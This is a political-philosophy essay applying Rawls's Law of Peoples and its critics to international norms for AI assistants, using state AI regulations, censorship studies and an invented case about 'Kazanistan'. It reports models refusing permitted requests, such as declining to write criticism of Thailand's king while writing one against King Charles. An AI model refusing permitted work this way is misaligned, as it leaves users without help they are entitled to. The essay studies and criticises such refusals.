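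Singapore's lowest civil liberties scores, each 1 out of 4, are for media independence, freedom of assembly and association, academic freedom and judicial independence. Apart from judicial independence, these are mostly freedoms that Rawls leaves off his list. Singapore therefore comes close to qualifying largely because the list omits what its government restricts. Liberals who find the list too short would call this a fault. Rawls's defenders think it supports the list, because Singapore is well governed and peaceful, and most liberal governments already treat it as an equal.

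### What these governments require of AI

China has the most detailed rules. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. It also forbids discrimination and false information. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

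A technical document of February 2024 explains how companies should test their models. A company keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is tested on. The company also keeps a bank of questions that the model should answer, some of them about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent. A chatbot that refused every question about politics would fail, so companies have to train models to discuss politics acceptably.

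Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-generated content. A national standard based on the 2024 document took effect that November, and an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time.

Chinese officials published a draft of the 2023 rules in April of that year, took comments for a month and then softened several provisions, including one that would have required all generated content to be true and accurate. This consultation is a small example of what Rawls wants from a decent government. But commenters could hardly have challenged the requirement to uphold socialist values, and companies do not have to publish the questions their models must refuse. A user who gets no answer about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 may not learn that the model refused because of a rule.

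The Gulf monarchies rely more on general speech laws. The UAE published a charter of broad AI principles in 2024, but its 2021 cybercrime law has more force because it makes damaging the state's reputation online a crime. In September 2025, its media regulator also prohibited using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval. Saudi Arabia issued social media rules that month. According to Freedom House, they ban mockery of others, displays of personal wealth and divisive language about tribal or regional identity, among other things. The rules also apply to people who post a chatbot's output.

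Singapore's main framework for generative AI, published in 2024, is voluntary. But a 2019 law on online falsehoods lets ministers order a person or platform to publish a correction, and a 2024 law bans realistic AI fakes of candidates during elections. Many democracies have considered similar bans on election fakes. The power to order corrections is more troubling because ministers can use it against statements that criticise them, although the recipient can appeal to a court.

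### How far do states already shape the answers?

Governments can influence AI models without a seat on any body that sets AI norms. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five developed elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's origin made more difference than the language of the question.

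Companies have replaced most of these models, so the percentages may be out of date. Chinese and American models also differ in ways other than the laws that govern them. But the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that political pressure explains much of it.

State influence can also reach models that no government regulates. Hannah Waight and colleagues, in *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), found large amounts of material from China's propaganda authorities in public collections of Chinese text used for training. Commercial models had memorised distinctive propaganda phrases. Giving an open model extra training on such material made its answers about Chinese institutions and leaders more positive. Commercial models also answered questions about these institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

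The extra training matters most, because it shows that the propaganda itself can change a model's answers. Without that training, the difference between languages might only reflect what Chinese speakers tend to believe. To have this effect, a government only had to publish a great deal of text and keep competing views offline, without negotiating with a developer or winning a vote. Excluding China from talks on shared norms would therefore not remove its influence on what models say. A people with little text online would have much less influence, even with a full vote.

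### Pressure from Washington

Liberal governments also try to influence the output of language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI output. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures.

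The American order is much narrower than China's rules. It covers what the government buys, not what companies may offer the public, and an American chatbot may criticise the president. But developers prefer not to maintain a separate model for one customer, so a large buyer's conditions can affect the models everyone uses. The order also treats one side's view of a political dispute as neutral. Officials in Kazanistan could likewise call a chatbot neutral if it presented their religious test for high office as common sense.

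Rawls's scheme would give the United States a seat and deny one to China, and the two countries' treatment of dissenters supports that distinction. That doesn't make the American government a disinterested judge of how AI should discuss politics. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's results, but the center chose both the questions and the standard of accuracy, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business.

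### Who would certify a decent people?

Someone would have to decide which governments qualify, and Rawls describes no institution that would do so. He leaves the judgement to his readers, which suits a work of philosophy, but a body that sets AI norms would need a list of members.

Liberal governments might draw up the list, since they are the first to agree on the Law of Peoples. Tan discusses an objection to giving them this power. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, European states used their own "standard of civilization" to decide who could join the international legal community, and labelling some societies "outlaw" seems to repeat the practice. Tan defends Rawls by arguing that the new standard is not specifically liberal, because non-liberal peoples accept it too. He also observes that no state now openly rejects human rights, and that governments that violate them deny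 doing so.

Tan's answer addresses which standard governments should meet, but not who should judge whether they meet it. The UAE and Britain could agree that no government should jail peaceful critics and still disagree about whether the UAE's 53 prisoners are peaceful critics or terrorists. If Britain's view settled the matter, the UAE would have reason to complain even if Britain were right. Britain also sells the UAE arms and seeks its investment, so it has reasons to be lenient as well as strict.

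Independent researchers could assess governments instead, but they disagree too. UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), an article on the V-Dem data, lists India among the world's autocracies, while Freedom House gives India 62 points and calls it partly free. Nord and colleagues say that in 2025 the United States stopped being a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Their score for the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third, though elections remained stable. Freedom House still rates the country free, with 81 points. Losing V-Dem's top label would not disqualify the United States, since an electoral democracy gives its members a far larger role than Rawls requires, but it would weaken an American claim to judge others.

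These researchers also measure something different from decency. Förster tried to test whether judges and officials sincerely believe that the law serves the common good, but she left the criterion out because she could not find a usable measure. She reasoned that independent courts would not prove sincere belief, and that corruption may reflect low pay or family obligations rather than insincerity. A certifying body could hardly omit the criterion, because sincere belief partly separates a decent government from one that keeps a consultative council for show. Closed governments also control much of the evidence. China, for example, does not publish the number of people it executes.

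On Rawls's principles, a mixed panel of liberal and decent peoples would be the fairest judge, because both kinds of peoples accept the standard. Its members would have to give reasons and review each country regularly, since a judgement about Kuwait made in 2005 would have been badly out of date by 2025. But the panel could not choose its own first members, so someone would have to decide which non-liberal governments were decent enough to join, and at that point only liberal governments would have seats.

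## Do the objections hold against a scheme for AI norms?

The objections to Rawls were about constitutions and human rights, and they may be stronger or weaker when peoples decide only how AI systems behave. An invented case helps to test them. Suppose that a Canadian developer has an assistant that people use all over the world, and that the government of Kazanistan makes four requests:

1. The assistant must not mock Islam when people use it in Kazanistan.
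2. If anyone there asks why only Muslims may hold high office, the assistant must defend the rule.
3. The assistant must not help a woman draft a protest that she plans to circulate outside her group's representative body.
4. The developer must make the ban on mocking Islam the default in every country.

Neither Rawls nor his critics discussed such requests, so the verdicts in the table and the changes to the scheme that follow extend their principles.

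| Request | On Rawls's principles | On cosmopolitan principles |
|---|---|---|
| No mockery of Islam in Kazanistan | Acceptable, if the government consults every group and Christians can still explain their beliefs | Unacceptable as a legal requirement, acceptable as a setting that users control |
| A defence of the religious test | Acceptable, if the assistant presents it as the government's case and admits that some members object | Unacceptable, though the assistant may explain the government's case |
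| No help with the protest | Unacceptable where it blocks a complaint that officials must hear; his text is unclear about other protests | Unacceptable |
| The ban on mockery as a worldwide default | Unacceptable as a demand, though Kazanistan may propose it to other peoples | Unacceptable |

No right on Rawls's list protects a joke about the Prophet. But Rawls insists that members of every religion must be able to practise their faith in peace and without fear (p. 74), which limits how broadly Kazanistan may define mockery. A Christian might ask the assistant why her church does not regard Muhammad as a prophet. An honest answer would contradict Islam without ridiculing it, and a decent government could not forbid it without interfering with her religion.

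Tan would reject even a narrow ban, because he makes freedom of expression a condition of good standing. But he need not object to a polite assistant. Many people would prefer an assistant that does not insult their religion, and a setting each user controls would give them one without restricting anyone else.

The defence of the religious test has some support in Rawls, who wants officials to justify the law in public. An assistant that explained the official case clearly could help members understand it and argue with it. If the assistant presented the case as its own conclusion and never mentioned that Christians object, members would hear less dissent than a decent society is supposed to allow. OpenAI's rule on balance in consumer ChatGPT would also exclude this, and the company promises to identify any information that a local version adds to an answer.

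### What Kazanistan may ask of other societies

If a decent people seeks influence abroad, Rawls requires it to respect other societies' independence and the religious and civil liberties of their members (p. 64). He adds that a state religion's authority at home does not extend politically to relations with other societies (p. 74). Canada repealed its last blasphemy law in 2018, and Canadians are free to ridicule any religion. So Kazanistan has no claim to a rule that would stop them.

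A default is weaker than a rule, however. If Canadians could switch it off, it would take away none of their legal rights, so Kazanistan may at least propose it. Its delegate would have to offer reasons that do not assume the truth of Islam. She might say that people of every religion dislike ridicule they did not ask for. Canada could accept that argument, but the argument supports a default that protects all religions, rather than Islam alone, and gives way when a user asks for satire.

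Kazanistan should also make its case to other peoples, not only to the developer. If it threatened to close its market unless the developer changed the default everywhere, it would bypass the societies whose members would live with the change.

This limit weakens the worry that decent peoples would make AI less free for everyone. But a Rawlsian who accepts it gives up some of the value of equal membership, because Kazanistan could not restrict what Canadians may discuss, though it could help write a ban on assisting with biological weapons.

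The limit applies only to influence that a society seeks, but restrictions can spread without anyone asking for them. The Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ran the study of political criticism that ABC News reported. As a user in Australia, the board sent seven requests to ten commercial models, asking for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join protests. The models were much more willing to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and Britain than in countries that punish such criticism, including Cambodia, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Claude, for example, wrote a pamphlet against King Charles but declined to write one against the king of Thailand.

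The board could not determine why. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. Thailand may have requested nothing, yet someone in Brisbane who wants to protest against its government gets less help. A duty on Kazanistan would not solve this problem. Developers would have to give their models the same requests about many governments, compare the refusals and correct the differences. A Rawlsian could easily accept this duty on developers, because no decent people has a claim to keep criticism of itself out of Australia.

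### A representative for each person

Rawls's critics complained that individuals have no representative of their own. This complaint is in one way stronger for local AI norms than for constitutions. A constitution has to settle some questions for everyone, such as whether Kazanistan has a religious test for high office, but an assistant can treat users differently. A Muslim who dislikes jokes about the Prophet can have an assistant that never makes them, while her Christian neighbour chooses other settings. Where people can choose for themselves, a delegate needs a further reason to pick one setting for all of them.

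Kazanistan might answer that a joke written for one person soon reaches others. That is a stronger reason to regulate what people publish than to regulate what an assistant may say to one user in private.

Individual settings cannot replace a representative when a developer makes one decision for every user, such as how far to train a model to defer to governments. Because a person who dislikes the result cannot switch it off, the original complaint applies fully to these shared norms.

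Pogge suggests representing the most important interests of persons in the international original position "alongside those of peoples". A modest version for AI would keep the peoples' delegates but require them to count interests that liberal and decent societies both recognise. People everywhere have an interest in getting accurate medical advice, keeping their conversations private and not being deceived by a system they rely on. Kazanistan would have little ground for refusing, because, as Pogge observes, defenders of non-liberal societies often stress how happy and secure individuals feel in them, and a government that argues this way already treats individuals' interests as important.

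A bolder change would let any user complain to the international body without her government's permission, as individuals can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights. A Christian in Kazanistan could then report that the local assistant misrepresents her faith, even if her delegate called the answers accurate. Her people's delegate would no longer be the only person who speaks for her, which is a large concession for a Rawlsian. The body would also need a standard for judging her complaint. If it applied liberal rights, Kazanistan would have joined on terms that only a liberal society could meet. Limiting complaints to the agreed list of human rights would avoid this problem.

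Pogge has a good reply to a Rawlsian who refuses even that much. He asks why a fair accommodation between those who accept normative individualism and those who reject it should be a theory that rejects it. A body that heard from both peoples and persons would be closer to a compromise.

### Adding information to the list

Rawls's list of human rights omits the freedom to seek and receive information, and AI makes the omission more serious. Readers notice when a censor closes their newspaper, but an AI assistant can leave things out of a fluent answer without the user noticing. Someone in Kazanistan who asks how the country chooses its judges might get an accurate account of the courts that omits every objection to the religious test, with no sign that such objections exist.

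Rawls's own reasoning suggests a partial remedy. He counts subsistence as a basic right because people need economic means to exercise any liberty sensibly (p. 65, note 1). They also need information. The right to emigrate is of little use to someone who cannot find out which countries might admit her, and members of a religion can hardly practise it without access to its texts.

The right to life can also depend on information. In February 2026, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the Iranian government cut most of the population off from the internet for 88 days. In Hendrix (2026), *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*, the researcher Kian Vesteinsson says such shutdowns left people unable to get life-saving medical information or check on their families.

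The scheme could therefore guarantee safety information and whatever people need to use the rights already on the list, including instructions for submitting a complaint. It could also require an assistant to say when the law has made it withhold something, and why. OpenAI promises safety information and such notices in consumer ChatGPT, so the requirements are not obviously impractical.

A Rawlsian gives up almost nothing by accepting the guarantees about safety and existing rights, because they follow from his own list. The notices would be less welcome in Kazanistan, because an assistant that admits to leaving out criticism of the religious test reveals that such criticism exists. But a government that could not tolerate even this would find it hard to claim that it defends its laws openly.

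The limits of this argument are harder to identify. Nearly any information helps somebody to exercise some liberty, so a cosmopolitan could extend the argument to everything in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration. Kazanistan's ban on mockery and its good standing would then be in doubt. A Rawlsian could try to distinguish information people need to use a right at all from information that merely helps them use it better. This distinction works for visas and medicines but is less clear for freedom of thought, because a Muslim who is wondering whether to leave her religion may need to read its harshest critics.

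Tan would still find the narrower guarantee inadequate, because a user could learn that the assistant had withheld an argument without learning what it was.

### Who hears a protest?

An assistant could help a woman like the one in Tan's example, who can complain only through a man such as the head of her household. It could explain the procedure, read documents aloud if she cannot read, find earlier rulings on women's rights and help her argue from Kazanistan's own idea of the common good. Her complaint would be harder to dismiss, and she would have her own copy to compare with whatever the man submitted. But he could still throw the complaint away, because she would still have no right to deliver it herself.

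The objection becomes stronger if the assistant refuses to help her, as Kazanistan requests. On Rawls's account, officials may reject a protest after hearing it, but they may not refuse to listen, and the assistant would turn her away before any official had heard her.

The assistant also cannot know where a draft will end up. A woman who starts a letter to her neighbours may later take it to her representative body. To stop only the protests that circulate outside that body, the assistant would have to ask her about her plans and trust her answers. A developer who wanted a reliable filter would probably block every complaint on the subject, including those that officials have a duty to answer.

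Kazanistan could reply that it regulates only the channel for dissent, since Rawls gives members the right to dissent "at some point in the procedure of consultation" (p. 72). But on the same page he describes dissent as "a form of public protest", which suggests that he did not want it confined to closed meetings. He does limit what dissenters may say, but an assistant that enforced the limit would decide which objections go too far, and nobody would have to explain its decision to the woman.

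The refusal would be worse if the assistant also gave the official defence of the religious test. Suppose the woman is a Christian who wants to be a judge. She asks the assistant why she cannot become one, and it gives her the government's case but refuses to help her respond. Officials might even come to treat the automatic explanation as the conscientious reply they owe her, though it would not be one unless somebody with the power to change the policy had considered her objection.

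To protect dissent, the scheme could require every assistant to help users write peaceful objections to a government's policies, wherever they plan to send them. It should also forbid assistants to report users for writing them. An assistant that helped the woman and then gave her name to the police would be more dangerous than one that refused, and Rawls's list already includes privacy.

This rule adds nothing to what decency requires for complaints within the consultation hierarchy, but it grants people who protest outside the hierarchy part of the freedom of expression that Rawls left off his list. He could defend the addition as a safeguard for consultation, because a representative is less likely to quietly drop a complaint that the neighbours have already read. However, a government that insisted on confining all dissent to official bodies could not join the scheme, even if it listened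 carefully to those bodies.

### Changing assistants is easier than changing countries

Tan doubted that the right to emigrate could justify toleration, because emigrants lose so much and may have nowhere to go. Changing assistants takes a few minutes, and the user keeps her home, her family and her legal rights. If people in Kazanistan could use foreign assistants, his objection would be much weaker for AI than for countries.

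Governments do not always leave that option open. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) analysed network measurements from 74 countries over two weeks in April 2026. Only China fully blocked ChatGPT, and it also blocked Google's Gemini. The report also found interference with five Western AI sites in Russia, but the low rates there may partly reflect ordinary network faults, since the same sites showed interference in Canada, Germany and the United States. Voidly has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes a virtual private network (VPN), a tool people use to get round censorship.

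Blocking individual chatbots may matter less than controlling the whole network. According to Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), Iran restructured its internet services so that only a privileged few could reach global platforms. Russia made sure state-approved websites would stay available during shutdowns. As Hendrix describes it, both governments used shutdowns to push people towards domestic services, and both acted against VPNs. According to Freedom House's *Tunnel Vision*, over a five-year period, governments in at least 21 of the 72 countries in the organisation's 2024 survey of internet freedom blocked tools for evading censorship, and some made using them a crime.

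People still get around restrictions on access. chongluadao.vn's *How users in China are constantly circumventing Anthropic's geographical restrictions* (2026) describes startups and researchers who reach Claude through relays and false identities. VPN use rose sharply in Turkey during protests and restrictions on social media in March 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *4.6 billion people were affected by internet censorship in 2025*. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because anyone can download open models and some are now small enough to run on a phone. Dissidents could share versions that generate criticism of their rulers.

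These methods favour people with money, technical skill and a tolerance for risk. A student in Shanghai may be able to use them, but an elderly woman in a village probably will not, and she may be the one who most needs help with a complaint. Governments have also begun to control the supply of models. Voidly's *AI blocked two ways* (2026) found that Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, was the most widely blocked AI service, restricted in 16 countries.

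People in China who use relays are getting around Anthropic's own restrictions, since the company does not offer Claude there. OpenAI will not serve Iranians, and their own government blocks Hugging Face. Tan called a right to leave a country hollow without a right to enter another, and a right to change assistants has the same weakness if foreign companies refuse to serve the people who want to switch. The weakness is smaller for assistants, because someone who already has an open model on her phone can use it without anyone's permission.

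None of the governments that block most heavily is decent, so their conduct is evidence of what is technically possible, not of what Kazanistan would do. But nothing on Rawls's list clearly forbids Kazanistan from blocking foreign assistants. The scheme would need a rule that governments may set norms for assistants offered in their territory but may not impose a general block on foreign ones or punish people for using them. The rule could allow exceptions for temporary measures taken for a stated reason. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI withdrew it from the country for about four weeks.

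Kazanistan would lose a good deal of control under this rule. Anyone who wanted jokes about the Prophet could get them from a foreign assistant, so the local ban would work more like a default than a law. A Rawlsian who values self-determination may find that loss too great. But he already requires decent societies to let people leave and to help them do so, and a government that can accept a citizen's emigration should also be able to accept her use of a foreign chatbot.

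The rule would not help with AI systems that governments use on people. If a court in Kazanistan used AI to assess evidence, a Christian defendant could not ask for a Canadian model instead. She would have to leave the country to escape the local norms, so for such systems the rule does not weaken Tan's objection.

### Taking part in a harm

If the developer builds the refusal Kazanistan wants, it helps cause the harm to the woman, whereas a company that never entered the market would only have failed to prevent it. Pogge argues that distinctions of this kind matter and that both of Rawls's theories overlook them. The parties to an original position judge rules by how well people will do under them, so they give harms that the rules authorise no more weight than equal harms that the rules fail to prevent.

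Pogge uses criminal law to illustrate the problem. A person may suffer as much from an unjust punishment as from a crime that the police failed to stop. But citizens take part in imposing the legal system, so he thinks they should give more weight to harms that officials inflict in their name.

The distinction matters for AI because two assistants can leave a user equally ignorant for different reasons. One may answer questions about women's rights badly because its developer had little text in her language. Another may refuse to answer them because its developer trained it to, at her government's request. On Pogge's argument, both developers have something to fix, but the trained refusal is the more serious wrong.

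It also gives Canada a reason to forbid its companies from building assistants with that refusal. Rawls rules out economic sanctions meant to make a decent people change its ways. But a ban meant to keep Canadians from helping to silence a protester might be permissible, even if it did nothing to reform Kazanistan. A Rawlsian would worry that a government could describe almost any sanction as a refusal to take part in wrongdoing. He could limit the exception to products whose main function is to violate the scheme's minimum standard, so that Canada could ban the sale of an assistant that blocks protests but not one that avoids jokes about Islam.

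A developer that refuses to build a restriction may not help the people the restriction would affect. Kazanistan could take an open model and train it to refuse, with no notices and no limits on what it withholds. The developer might reasonably conclude that users would be better off with its own assistant, even with the ban on mockery. Pogge's view allows for such considerations, since he says that an adequate view must balance how people fare with how others treat them. But the case for compromise is much weaker when the assistant must refuse to help with protests, because the developer would itself be cutting off the dissent that a decent society is supposed to hear.

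### Fixed rules for changing systems

Pogge also objects that Rawls's international rules are too rigid. In the domestic theory, the parties choose a criterion of justice, which citizens use to revise their institutions as circumstances change. In the international theory, the parties choose the rules directly, so if the rules stop serving peoples well, there is no agreed criterion for changing them.

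This objection is stronger for AI than for treaties or the conduct of war, because AI systems change quickly. Suppose the peoples agree that an assistant may decline to discuss certain subjects. When they adopt the rule, assistants only answer questions, so a woman who gets a refusal can still write her complaint herself. A few years later, people may rely on assistants to fill in forms, send letters and deal with government offices. The same rule would then let an assistant refuse to submit her complaint.

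The peoples could instead adopt a criterion and review the rules against it every year or two. They could, for example, prefer the norms that do most for those who find it hardest to get information or make themselves heard, a criterion modelled on Rawls's domestic principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Some rules should stay fixed, though. Pogge grants that rigid rules may lead to fewer errors and fewer corrupt judgements, which is a good reason not to reopen a ban on using AI for persecution every time a government proposes an exception.

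A criterion would also help with problems that no single agreement causes. Rawls himself warns in *Political Liberalism* that many separate agreements can add up to unfair conditions even if each was fair. Pogge argues that this happens between countries, because rich ones can use their bargaining power to shape the rules in their favour and then bargain from an even better position. The same could happen with deals between governments and AI developers. After fifty of them, the preferences of the governments that paid most might be built into the model that everyone uses, even though a review of each deal might find nothing wrong. A poor country could then only accept the model or do without.

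A criterion would be the hardest change for a Rawlsian to accept, because it would rank norms by their effects on individuals, and Canada and Kazanistan would disagree about what it means for a Christian to be heard. A Rawlsian might prefer to keep the principles fixed and have the peoples reconsider their interpretation at regular intervals, since Rawls already has the parties choose among interpretations. That would let the rules keep up with the technology, but the peoples would have no agreed way to tell whether a new interpretation was better than the old one.

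### Is a company bound as a people is?

Rawls forbids liberal governments from offering a decent people incentives to liberalise, but lets private persons fund such efforts. If the Canadian developer counts as a private person, it may refuse all four requests, criticise the religious test and even design its assistant to encourage reform. If it must follow the same rules as a people, it may still say what it thinks, but it must not use access to its model to pressure Kazanistan.

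A company resembles a private person in some respects. It has no citizens or territory, and a newspaper that declines to print a government's propaganda wrongs nobody. But an AI developer may control something closer to a public service. OpenAI says AI is increasingly recognised as critical national infrastructure, "on a par with electricity", and that only a few countries could develop the most advanced models themselves. If a foreign company threatened to cut off Kazanistan's electricity until the country let Christians become judges, the threat would look much more like a sanction than a foundation's grant to a newspaper.

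In his reply to Rawls about private critics, Tan says that a principle of toleration is meant to regulate background institutions, so it is not enough to point out what private persons may do within them. When a few companies' defaults determine what most people can easily find out, those defaults are part of the background. A company that sets them should follow the norms that peoples share, even if it is privately owned.

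It therefore makes sense for a company's standing to depend on what it is doing. The developer should be free to refuse to build a restriction it thinks wrong, and to explain why. It should not withdraw medical advice from everyone in Kazanistan to get the country's constitution changed. If it runs a system for Kazanistan's courts or schools, it is doing the government's work and should meet at least the human rights standard that binds the government. To accept this, a Rawlsian would have to give up the simple division between peoples, whose official conduct the Law of Peoples regulates, and private persons, whom it mostly leaves alone.

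Even without a threat from Kazanistan, the developer might still make the ban on mocking Islam its default everywhere, because one model is cheaper to maintain than two. Canada could hardly force it to offer jokes about religion, since companies and their staff have freedom of expression too. But the scheme could require developers to disclose when they extend a change requested by one government to other countries. People in Toronto could then choose another assistant, and Canada's delegate could ask Kazanistan's delegate why their government had made the request.
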